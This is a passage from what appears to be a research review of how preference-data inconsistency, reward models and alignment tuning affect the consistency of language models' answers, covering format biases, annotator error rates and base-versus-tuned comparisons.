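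These correlations show that the methods put the dilemmas in a similar order, which suggests that the models' judgments were fairly consistent and that the yes/no format distorted them. The distortion still matters to anyone who relies on yes/no answers, such as a company that uses a model to approve or reject posts. The correlations also do not show that a user who rephrases an open question will always get the same reply.

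Reasoning before answering also reduced some of the effects. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's gap moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's gap on the yes/no test hardly changed, but its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting.

### Labels and order in driving dilemmas

Oh and Demberg found strong format effects in a separate study of moral judgments. They used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model must choose who survives. Takemoto had earlier used such dilemmas to infer models' values, but the questions were unbalanced. The option labeled "Case 1" saved the older people about three times in four, so a model that usually answered "Case 1" seemed to value the old over the young. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to (A) and (B), almost all of Llama 2's apparent preferences reversed.

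They then balanced the questions and gave four open models 16 versions of each, with different labels, orders, separators and instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, changed its answer 16% of the time on average when the labels remained "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% of the time when they were letters. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of dilemmas. Mistral 7B changed its answer 78% of the time when the two scenarios swapped places but only 10% of the time when just the labels did, which suggests that it was mostly choosing by position.

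Some of these changes have causes other than the format. The models ran at a setting that allows some randomness, and one version of the question was about which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, which is arguably a different question.

The models did much better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the instructions. This fits Huang's results for clear cases. However, the model was correct on every version of a question only 65% of the time, so some instability remained even when the questions were clear.

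Oh and Demberg also tested two versions of OLMo. The version trained on example answers picked "Case 2" 99% of the time, and the version after DPO picked it 96% of the time. Preference tuning therefore did not create this bias, although training on the example answers might have.

### Instability created by scoring

Some reported instability comes from how models' answers are scored, not from the answers themselves. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to scoring methods that missed correct answers in unexpected wording. They also blamed methods that compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of reading what the model writes.

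In Huang's data, for example, a strict scoring program rejected 2,400 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's yes/no answers at its highest reasoning setting, but 2,399 of them were usable. The model had put "yes" or "no" in bold and added a full stop. The share of answers that the program could parse also varied with the wording and order of the question, so discarding the rest could make a model's views appear to change.

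Scoring errors cannot explain all the format effects, because many remain when the answers are clear. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* also found that rewording questions as yes/no questions significantly changed answers across models, tasks and three languages.

### Tuning may create or strengthen format effects

A yes/no format can trigger an unstable answer, but the model must have learned its response to the format at some stage of training. Huang tested only finished commercial models, so the study cannot show whether the bias towards "no" came from pretraining, example answers or preference data. The researchers who first reported the yes–no bias suspected that tuning caused it.

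Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for that suspicion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply from the model. Four of five base models rarely gave up a correct answer to follow a cue, while their tuned versions often did. In OLMo 2, the largest rise in this behavior came with training on example answers, before preference tuning. These results count against the claim that pretraining causes most of the instability, but they don't show that annotators' comparisons cause it either.

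The exception was a Qwen base model, which followed the cues even more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, though they could not test it. If they are right, a tendency in a base model may come from the tuning of an earlier model.

Tuning can also outweigh the base model when it addresses a question directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tuned three base models on survey questions that divide demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied each group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On the questions covered by training, the models favoured the more common opinions more strongly than the data did. The size of this exaggeration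 depended more on the choice and order of training methods than on the base model.

This may be compatible with the cross-tuning results. Liu and colleagues trained models on the opinions they later tested, whereas Itzhak and colleagues tested biases that their tuning data did not specifically target. Tuning may determine the answers it teaches directly, while the base model may have more influence on biases that tuning does not target.

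Liu and colleagues also tried to make the tuned models change their answers. One intervention, called Override, flipped 58% of answers in Llama models that had favoured neither party after both training stages, but only 2% in those that had favoured Republican answers after both. This supports the argument that conflicting data can leave answers easy to change, although these interventions were meant to change the answers, unlike harmless rewordings.

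## Whether inconsistency in the data averages out or reaches the finished model

Random mistakes weaken a preference in the data without reversing it. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and misclicks or tiredness then flip a fifth of the choices at random. The recorded preference for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. If p is the true share of annotators who prefer A and f is the share of choices that flip, then

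recorded share − 0.5 = (1 − 2f) × (p − 0.5)

so A keeps its lead as long as fewer than half of the choices flip.

Developers need more data to make up for the mistakes. In a close contest, the number of comparisons needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of the lead's size. Flipped choices shrink the lead, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons if 20% of choices flip, and 25 times as many if 40% do.

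Smaller gaps are also easier to overturn, since an error of 1 point in the scores would reverse a gap of 0.75 but not one of 1.39. However, random mistakes shrink any accidental preferences in the same data, such as a preference for a technical term, along with the real ones. They therefore make a model's real preferences easier to overturn only if the error that overturns them comes from outside that data.

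### One annotator per pair

Averaging out inconsistency requires many judgments of the same thing, which preference datasets rarely contain. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that public datasets usually include each pair of answers only once, with a single choice between them.

On a contested question, 60% of annotators might prefer one answer and 40% the other. If the dataset contains two equivalent wordings of the question, each judged by one annotator, the two records conflict with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Taking the majority of five annotators per wording only lowers this to 43%, because each majority favours the more popular answer just 68% of the time. The conflict rate falls to 26% with 25 annotators per wording and to about 4% with 101. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating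 a 60/40 split to within ten points, with 95% confidence, takes 93 judgments of the same pair, a workload they call unacceptable.

A reward model that memorised every pair would therefore learn opposite preferences for these two wordings almost half the time. But reward models apply what they learn from one prompt to similar ones, so a thousand related questions with one annotator each can work much like one question with a thousand annotators. Learning opposite preferences is most worrying for subjects the data seldom cover, and for training that goes on long enough to fit individual choices.

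Reward models sometimes score a rejected answer above the chosen one, even on pairs they trained on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, each with the examples in a different order, and averaged the ten score gaps for every training pair. In about 25% of pairs, the average favoured the rejected answer. In one pair, a user had asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The ten models scored the advice higher by an average of 5.86 points. The rest of the data had outweighed that annotator's choice, as expected if inconsistency averages out.

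### How many choices are wrong, and which ones

Estimates of the error rate vary a lot. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) cite an earlier finding that 19% to 37% of crowd annotators' preferences are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the error rate in HH-RLHF at 39%, well above the 25% of pairs for which Wang and colleagues' models contradicted the human label.

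Agreement rates give another estimate of how often annotators err. If two annotators err independently at the same rate f, they agree with probability f² + (1 − f)². The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would then mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd annotators only about 63% of the time, which would mean an error rate of 24.5%.

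All of these figures depend on what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues' method flags any choice that disagrees with reward models trained on all annotators' choices, so it treats an annotator with a consistent minority preference the same as a careless one. The wide range in the figures probably reflects this problem more than differences in how careful the annotators were.

Researchers usually simulate errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs picked at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still calls this the standard procedure. Real errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and two checks with GPT-4 are consistent with this.

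Wang and colleagues sorted a separate set of pairs by the average gap between the scores their ten reward models gave the chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the recorded choices in the 500 pairs where the models most strongly favoured the chosen answer, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and only 16.4% in the 500 pairs where the models most strongly favoured the rejected answer. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It gave the same verdict every time for more than half of the pairs with the largest score gaps, and for fewer than 40% of those with the smallest. GPT-4 has its own biases and may share some of them with reward models, but the pattern is strong.

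Clustering matters because the averaging argument applies separately to each kind of question. If 60% of choices are wrong on some narrow subject, more data on that subject reinforces the reward model's error, however accurate annotators are on other subjects. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest average gaps did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two tenths did no better than guessing.

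Clustered errors can also do less harm than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a small Qwen model compare clips of a simulated cart balancing a pole. The model picked the wrong clip 45.8% of the time, yet a program trained on its choices learned to balance the pole. When the same share of labels was flipped at random instead, the program failed completely. The Qwen model's mistakes evidently left the important comparisons intact, since the reward learned from its choices was still accurate in most situations. An error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage without some account of where the errors fall.

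### When almost everyone agrees

Very lopsided preferences can cause a different problem, in which a tiny change in the data has a large effect on a comparison that nobody made. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, trace it to the way the Bradley–Terry model combines preferences. Because score gaps add up, odds multiply:

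odds(i over j) = odds(i over k) × odds(k over j)

Suppose annotators prefer k to j 2% of the time (odds of 1 to 49) and i to k 98.01% of the time (odds of about 49 to 1). The two cancel, and the model predicts an even split between i and j. If they instead prefer i to k 99.99% of the time, the odds are 9,999 to 1, and the model predicts that 99.5% prefer i to j. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.) A change of about two percentage points in the preference for i over k changes the predicted preference for i over j by almost 50.

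The example is less strange than it looks, because answer k loses badly to both i and j and may simply be terrible. Comparing two good answers with a terrible one provides very little evidence about which of the two is better, so the formula's prediction rests on whatever small difference there is between the two results. Two reward models could then fit the data almost equally well, even though one predicts a nearly even chance between i and j and the other predicts a near-certain winner.

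Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same sensitivity can arise in any model where a preference is a smooth, increasing function of the difference between two scores. For the Bradley–Terry model, their formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that the prediction changes more than twice as fast as the input for about 7% of all possible combinations of the two known preferences, and more than ten times as fast for 0.3%. Ordinary disagreement falls outside this region. For example, if 60% prefer k to j, raising the preference for i over k from 70% to 72% moves the predicted preference for i over j only from 77.8% to 79.4%.

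This sensitivity is mainly a risk when the data are very consistent, because random mistakes limit it. If a fifth of all choices flip at random, no recorded preference can go above 80% or below 20%, and the prediction can never change more than about 1.6 times as fast as the input.

Reward models may also become overconfident when a dataset contains only one choice per pair. Every pair then looks unanimous, and a model that fits the choices too closely will produce extreme gaps between the two answers' scores. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known winner. The model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size amounts to 98% confidence in the worse answer.

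To test whether a language model could inherit the sensitivity, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The data favoured the first animal over the second 99% of the time and never compared the first with the third. The preference for the second over the third ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, with a separate model trained for each step. The researchers then asked each model 200 times to choose between the first and third animals. A fairly small change in the data raised the preference for the first from near zero to near certainty.

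The jumps did not always come where the theory predicts, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the model and difficulties in training may explain this. The test also put each pair of animals in a separate prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not connect scores across prompts. The experiment shows that small changes in lopsided data can flip a tuned model's answer, but the cause may be how the model generalises from one question to another.

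### Adding errors on purpose

The most direct way to test whether errors average out is to add them to the data and train on the result. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 by training a small language model, T5-Large, to summarise Reddit posts and to continue conversations from Anthropic's data. They treated a larger reward model's choices as error-free, corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%, and tuned the small model on them with DPO. They then measured how often the reward model scored the tuned model's answers above those of the starting model.

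Below an error rate of 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The tuned model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% error, and lost slightly more than half when the choices were completely random. This accelerating decline is consistent with random flips, because the first ten points of error remove a fifth of every lead in the data, while the increase from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

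Gao and colleagues also varied the kind of error. One version flipped choices at random, another made mistakes more likely when two answers were close in quality, and a third added random errors to the scores before comparing them. All three did about the same harm, and they conclude that the rate of error matters but the type does not. The result for the balancing pole contradicts this as a general rule. The likely explanation is that none of the errors they tested depended on what an answer contained. An annotator who always favours longer answers makes errors that depend on content, and the effects of such shared biases add up differently.

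Páez Franco (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The experiments trained programs in simulation to swing up a pendulum, land a spacecraft and walk on two legs. The feedback came from a simulated annotator, and each of its preferences had a set probability of being reversed. Reversing 25% of them did significant harm on the spacecraft and walking tasks, whether the program selected comparisons at random or selected those for which its predictions were least certain. On the pendulum task, it did significant harm only when the comparisons were random.

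These tasks involve no language, and hardware limits kept the number of comparisons low, so the errors had less chance to cancel out. The programs also learned from scratch. A language model that already writes well before preference tuning depends much less on the comparisons, which may be why Gao and colleagues found so much more tolerance for errors.

Newer experiments with larger models also show a gradual decline, and they show which judgments get worse first. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate how strongly they prefer one answer over another on a scale from −3 to 3. They replaced a share of these ratings with random values and tested the reward model on RewardBench. The table shows how often it ranked the better answer first.

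| Share of records replaced | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 53.2% |

The errors are milder than the first column suggests, because a random value between −3 and 3 points the right way three times in seven. Replacing half of the records therefore reverses only about 21% of them. With three-quarters of the records replaced, the reward model was still right on about 87% of ordinary chat pairs, but it was close to guessing on the hard ones, where the two answers differ in subtle ways. Overall accuracy can thus hide a large loss on close calls, where models' answers are already most sensitive to wording.

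Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted records up or down by one level, and overall accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they shifted every record. They describe this as robustness to systematic errors, but they chose the direction of each shift at random, whereas a systematic bias would push most records the same way. A one-level shift also cannot reverse a preference, though it can turn a slight one into a tie.

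Errors also harm training on tasks with checkable answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses in mathematical accuracy once 20% to 30% of the data were wrong, and found no safe level of error. Noisier data also led models to write shorter chains of reasoning. These results concern wrong answers to mathematical problems rather than conflicting preferences, but they count against the idea that reinforcement learning in general is robust to bad data.

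### The same data can produce different reward models

Random errors in the data can affect a reward model even when they cancel on average, because each training run learns from a limited number of examples in a particular order. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports training the same reward model five times with different random seeds. Scores on the RewardBench 2 test suite varied by about 0.011 overall, but by 0.072 in the category that tests subtle distinctions. Fixing the seed reduced the latter variation to 0.008, so most of it came from chance in training.

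*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared the scores that ten scoring layers gave to individual answers. All ten were attached to one small Google model, Gemma 2B, and trained on the same preference data. Their scores for a single good answer typically had a variance of more than 3, which is a spread of nearly 2 points either side of the average. The layers also disagreed about the gap between good and bad answers, so different zero points don't fully explain the spread. The paper does not report how often the layers disagreed about which answer was better, which matters more for tuning. Each layer also trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may be left over from random starting values.

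Differences like these matter because tuning favors the answers that a reward model scores highest, instead of averaging over the model's errors. If 16 equally good answers have scores with independent random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error, which averages about 1.8 points. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* likewise argues that RLHF amplifies a reward model's errors instead of suppressing them. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated assistant that has three possible answers. Tuning to noisy scores made the assistant worse in 39% of 1,000 trials, though they chose the size of the errors themselves.

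This could make answers unstable as well as worse. If rewording a prompt gave all 16 answers new and unrelated errors, the same answer would score highest for both wordings only one time in 16. That would be harmless if the answers differed only in style, but not if some were yes and others no. If the reward model's errors were the same for both wordings, it would be just as inaccurate, but the assistant would give the same answer to both.

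### What rewording does to a reward model

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested this by changing the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response ranks higher. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typos, while others were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct computer program. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, sometimes worse than guessing. Of the seven models that output a score, the one most accurate on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

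Format alone could mislead the reward models. In RewardBench's maths problems, the final number is always in a box in correct solutions and under a heading in wrong ones. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%.

Ordinary paraphrases lowered accuracy much less than the other changes did. On a reward model that the researchers trained on HelpSteer2, paraphrasing both the prompt and the answers lowered accuracy by 5.0 points for ordinary chat, 6.6 for hard chat, 11.8 for safety and 4.9 for reasoning. The other changes lowered it by 9.1 to 21.9 points. The paraphrase figures are the relevant ones for how chat models respond to real users.

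Accuracy also understates how many rankings change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 8 rankings in 100 go from right to wrong and 3 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 5 points, though 11 rankings have changed. But some changes may be justified, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand.

Reward models have improved since, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording can still reverse how recent leading models rank answers. The method identifies the words that most affect an answer's score, has GPT-4o replace them with near-synonyms, and repeats this until the ranking flips. The search shows that harmful paraphrases exist but doesn't measure how often a user would write one by accident.

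The altered texts in the published examples are also only loosely equivalent to the originals. In one, a gentle reply to a user who drinks to feel better becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", and a human annotator might well like that version less. Another test added a warning to the better answer, saying it may be harmful or misleading, and a recommendation to the worse one. An annotator who took the warning seriously would change their mind too.

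None of these tests shows that inconsistent annotators are the cause. A reward model could be sensitive to wording because its base model was, or because correct answers in its training data happened to share a format. If annotators' inconsistency were the cause, reward models trained on more consistent choices should be less sensitive to rewording, but neither study made that comparison.

### Similar questions with different answers

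A good reward model should keep its ranking under paraphrase but also distinguish between questions that differ in meaning. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the second ability with pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. For the RAM question, a good reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher than "Read-Only Memory". It should also score "Random Access Memory" higher as an answer to the RAM question than to the ROM question.

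Shen and colleagues built such pairs from four datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. Reward models based on LLaMA 7B matched the right answer to a question 53.6% of the time and the right question to an answer 49.4% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. On 100 examples, majority votes by three of the researchers scored 82.8% and 81.7% on the same two tasks.

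The same reward models correctly predicted annotators' choices on 75.6% of ordinary test pairs. They had apparently learned what a good answer looks like without learning to check it against the question. Standard training encourages this because both answers in a recorded pair usually address the same question, and a reward model can often pick the winner from style alone. This weakness would exist even if every annotator were perfectly consistent. The models are also old and small, so the result is not a measure of current ones.

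### Worse answers or less stable answers

Shen and colleagues tested whether the weakness affects a finished chatbot. They tuned two LLaMA 7B models on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. One used the standard reward model, and the other used a reward model with extra training on pairs of similar questions. On 500 new questions, human judges preferred the second chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the first one's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The judges' average rating for usefulness was 57.8% for the second chatbot and 50.9% for the first, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly differed. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers from 1 to 10, the second chatbot scored 3.89 to the first's 3.44 on single questions, and 3.18 to 2.39 on longer conversations.

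Wu and colleagues report a comparable benefit from a reward model trained to give paraphrases similar scores. They used it to choose the best of 64 answers, and also tuned a language model on answers chosen this way. An AI judge preferred the resulting answers to those obtained with a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

These are the clearest signs that a reward model's inconsistency reaches the assistant, but both studies measured whether the answers were better, and neither tested whether the finished assistants answered consistently when a question was reworded. Gao and colleagues' win rates have the same limitation. Measures of quality don't show how stable an assistant is. An assistant tuned on bad data may give the same poor answer to every wording of a question, while one that switches between two contradictory answers may lose nothing in a quality test if judges rate both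 equally.

Gao and colleagues corrupted the annotators' choices, while Shen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues left the choices unchanged and altered how the reward model was trained. Errors in the choices clearly make assistants worse once the errors are common enough, and a more consistent reward model makes assistants somewhat better. It is reasonable to infer from these two results that inconsistent annotators make an assistant's answers less stable, but none of these experiments tested the whole process from annotators to answers.

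An example from Shen and colleagues partly addresses stability. A user asked whether "lemonade" is countable, and whether it is correct to ask a waiter for "a lemonade". One chatbot, tuned with the standard reward model, said that the word is uncountable and cannot refer to a single glass, but a few sentences later recommended asking for "a lemonade" in a restaurant. The other chatbot said that the word is usually uncountable but can also mean a glass of lemonade. The researchers noticed that the first chatbot's answers tended to become less useful as they went on, but they did not count how many contradicted themselves.

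## Whether models answer less consistently after alignment training

Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures how stable the answers are, which the experiments with corrupted data did not do. But developers change many things between the two versions. A difference in stability could come from the example answers, the preference data, later reinforcement learning, or the special prompts that researchers need to get answers from a base model.

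### Base and tuned models on questions of value

Moore and colleagues found that tuned models were generally less consistent than their base models. They used 8,000 questions written by GPT-4 on topics from the United States, China, Germany and Japan, including controversial topics such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. They compared answers across paraphrases, answer formats, translations and different questions on the same topic. They also put the controversial American questions to 165 people, of whom 81 answered every paraphrase of a question and 84 answered several questions on a single topic.

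Base and tuned models differed most in how consistently they answered different questions on the same topic. The table gives the inconsistency scores for Meta's Llama 3 70B and for people. A score of 0 means identical answers, and the maximum is about 0.46.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
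| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

After tuning, Llama 3 was perfectly consistent on its best topic and close to maximally inconsistent on its worst. The base model was not perfectly consistent on any topic, so tuning improved consistency on at least one.

Paraphrases test stability more directly, but the evidence from them is less clear. The tuned models other than Llama 3 were less consistent across paraphrases than their base models. The paper contradicts itself on Llama 3. Its text describes the tuned model as 33% less consistent, but a figure caption names Llama 3 as the exception to base models being more consistent.

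### How a hesitant model can look stable

Moore and colleagues did not count how often a model changed its answer. They compared the probabilities it gave to each option, using a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, the standard form is

divergence = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a rewording moves a model's support for euthanasia from 55% to 45%. Its preferred answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.007 bits. If another model's support falls from 95% to 70%, it still supports euthanasia, but the divergence is 0.085 bits, about 12 times as large. Judging by its maximum of 0.46, Moore and colleagues' variant takes a square root, which narrows the difference. On their scale the two changes score about 0.04 and 0.12, so the flip still scores less than a third as high as the other change.

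Users would see the opposite pattern if each model picked its answers at random according to these probabilities. The first model would contradict itself between the two wordings about half the time and the second about a third of the time.

A base model that is unsure of everything can therefore get a good score, and tuning can worsen the score just by making the model more confident. A model whose support swings between 67% and 33% scores 0.12, the average for Llama 3's base version. One that swings between 76% and 24% scores 0.19, the average for the tuned version. These two models would flip on the same questions. Tuning would only have to multiply the log-odds by about 1.6 to turn the first into the second.

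The paper does not control for this. Moore and colleagues had a sensible reason to choose the divergence, since a count of preferred answers treats a model that wavers around 50% the same as one that reverses itself with complete confidence. An appendix repeats part of the analysis with a measure based only on preferred answers. The gap between models and people shrinks on that measure, partly because people could only answer yes or no, so even a half-hearted change of mind counted in full. But the researchers did not use this measure to check the gap between base and tuned models.

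Moore and colleagues also prompted base models differently, first giving them a worked example in which the question was "Is this a question?" and the answer was yes. Tuned models did not need one. The need for examples is common in this kind of research. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* likewise gives base models three examples because they tend to be unstable when asked directly. A base model's score therefore depends partly on the examples.

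### Does tuning only make models more decided?

The evidence on whether preference tuning makes models favor one answer more strongly is mixed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that DPO widened the margin between answers by about 5% in a version of Llama 3.1, and that the model's confident errors rose from 102 to 132. Margins did not grow in the same way in Qwen3-8B, which started out much less certain. A 5% change is far too small to explain Llama 3's scores, though earlier training on example answers could have had a larger effect.

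Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly, though for a different purpose, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled records of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Tuned models almost always predicted responses less accurately than their base models. The average difference for models tuned to follow instructions was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

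People choose inconsistently, so a model that becomes more confident after tuning will give too little probability to their less common choices. Greater confidence alone would leave the model's most likely answer unchanged, and that answer would match people's choices as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often, so tuning must also have changed some of the most likely answers. This doesn't make the models less stable, since a new answer can be as stable as the old one, but it means that a comparison of base and tuned models reflects more than a change in confidence.

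### Euthanasia and women's rights

Tuned Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for inconsistency on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. The people in Moore and colleagues' study were also inconsistent on euthanasia and consistent on women's rights. The tuned model may have learned this pattern from annotators who were torn about euthanasia, but these scores don't establish that.

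A simpler possible explanation is the choice of questions. Three of the five on euthanasia asked whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, and whether people should have the right to decide how they die. The other two asked whether legal euthanasia could be misused and whether it could lead to a slippery slope. Someone who wants euthanasia to be legal but tightly regulated might well say yes to all five. The scoring counts three of those answers as support and two as opposition, which gives a score of about 0.44, nearly the maximum. This is less likely to happen with the questions on women's rights, because someone who wants equal pay for equal work will probably also want laws against discrimination. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore be a coherent view with reservations, which a tuned model may express better than a base model.

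Even if the wavering is real, it may not come from annotators. The base model was already somewhat less consistent on euthanasia, presumably because people disagree about it in the training text, and tuning that made the model's answers more definite would widen the difference. The 165 participants also did not supply Llama 3's preference data. Moore and colleagues had no access to the tuning data and leave the cause open. Binz and colleagues' results also count against annotators as the source, since a model that had picked up people's hesitations from its annotators ought to predict people better after tuning.

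### Saying no and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, make a stronger case against tuning. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 moral dilemmas and compared the answers with people's. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes the four studies. The first used 13 dilemmas, on topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. A representative sample of 285 Americans answered the same questions. The second study used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and the third used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

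The models were biased both towards inaction and towards the word "no", and a single question is not enough to distinguish the two. If a model answers "no" when someone asks whether to quit a worthwhile job they hate, either bias could explain the answer. Asking whether to stay separates them, because a model that favours inaction will now say "yes", while one that favours "no" will say "no" again.

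Omission bias, the preference for inaction, is well known in people, but the models showed it more strongly. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People showed little of the models' bias towards answering "no".

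In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model had "induced" the biases. In the paper, as quoted by 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues attribute the biases to the attempt to fit models to what a company and its users consider good behaviour for a chatbot.

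Centaur is the most useful model in this comparison because it had also gone through extra training, in its case on human choices. Extra training alone therefore does not produce the biases. Training a model to choose as people do in experiments evidently differs from training it to give answers that people like. Annotators who don't lean towards "no" themselves may still prefer a chatbot that advises caution, and a chatbot that has learned caution may say no to whatever a user proposes. The bias would then be a side effect of annotators' shared preference for cautious advice rather than a copy of their own inconsistency. Nobody has tested this by examining the annotators' comparisons.

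The base model is weaker evidence, because hesitation can hide a bias here too. In Huang's formula for close calls, a format effect that splits one undecided model's answers 82% to 18% between two versions of a question splits another's only 54% to 46% if that model shifts between answers ten times as gradually. The second model would seem almost unbiased, even though the format effect is equally strong in both. Neither Dolan nor 404 Media reports how hesitant the base model was.

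The comparison also covers only one family of models and treats everything Meta did after pretraining as one step. It can therefore show the effect of chatbot tuning as a whole, but not of preference data in particular. Huang later separated the effects of word, position and verdict, and showed that a lean towards "no" can have several components, which may not all have the same origin.

### A result in the opposite direction

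Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, found that tuning reduced yes–no bias. They tested eight base models and their tuned versions, from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families, on factual questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The right answer was yes for half of the questions, so they could measure bias as

(number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

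The tuned versions were less biased on average, by 0.04 to 0.17 depending on the questions and the prompt. The direction of the bias varied with the model family, the set of questions and the prompt. All four families leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions when the prompt contained no examples, and three of them leaned towards "no" on the other set.

This formula has the opposite weakness to Moore and colleagues' divergence, because it counts only the more probable answer. A base model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% on every question gets the maximum score of 1, although it is nearly undecided. Tuning could remove most of that bias just by helping the model apply facts it has already learned to the question. No fact settles a moral dilemma, so tuning could plausibly reduce the bias on factual questions about iguanas and increase it on moral questions about whistleblowing.

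Bhatt and Ivanova also found that adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the bias in three of the four families. The example that Moore and colleagues gave only to base models may therefore have made those models look steadier than they otherwise would have.

### Biases that grew after tuning in older models

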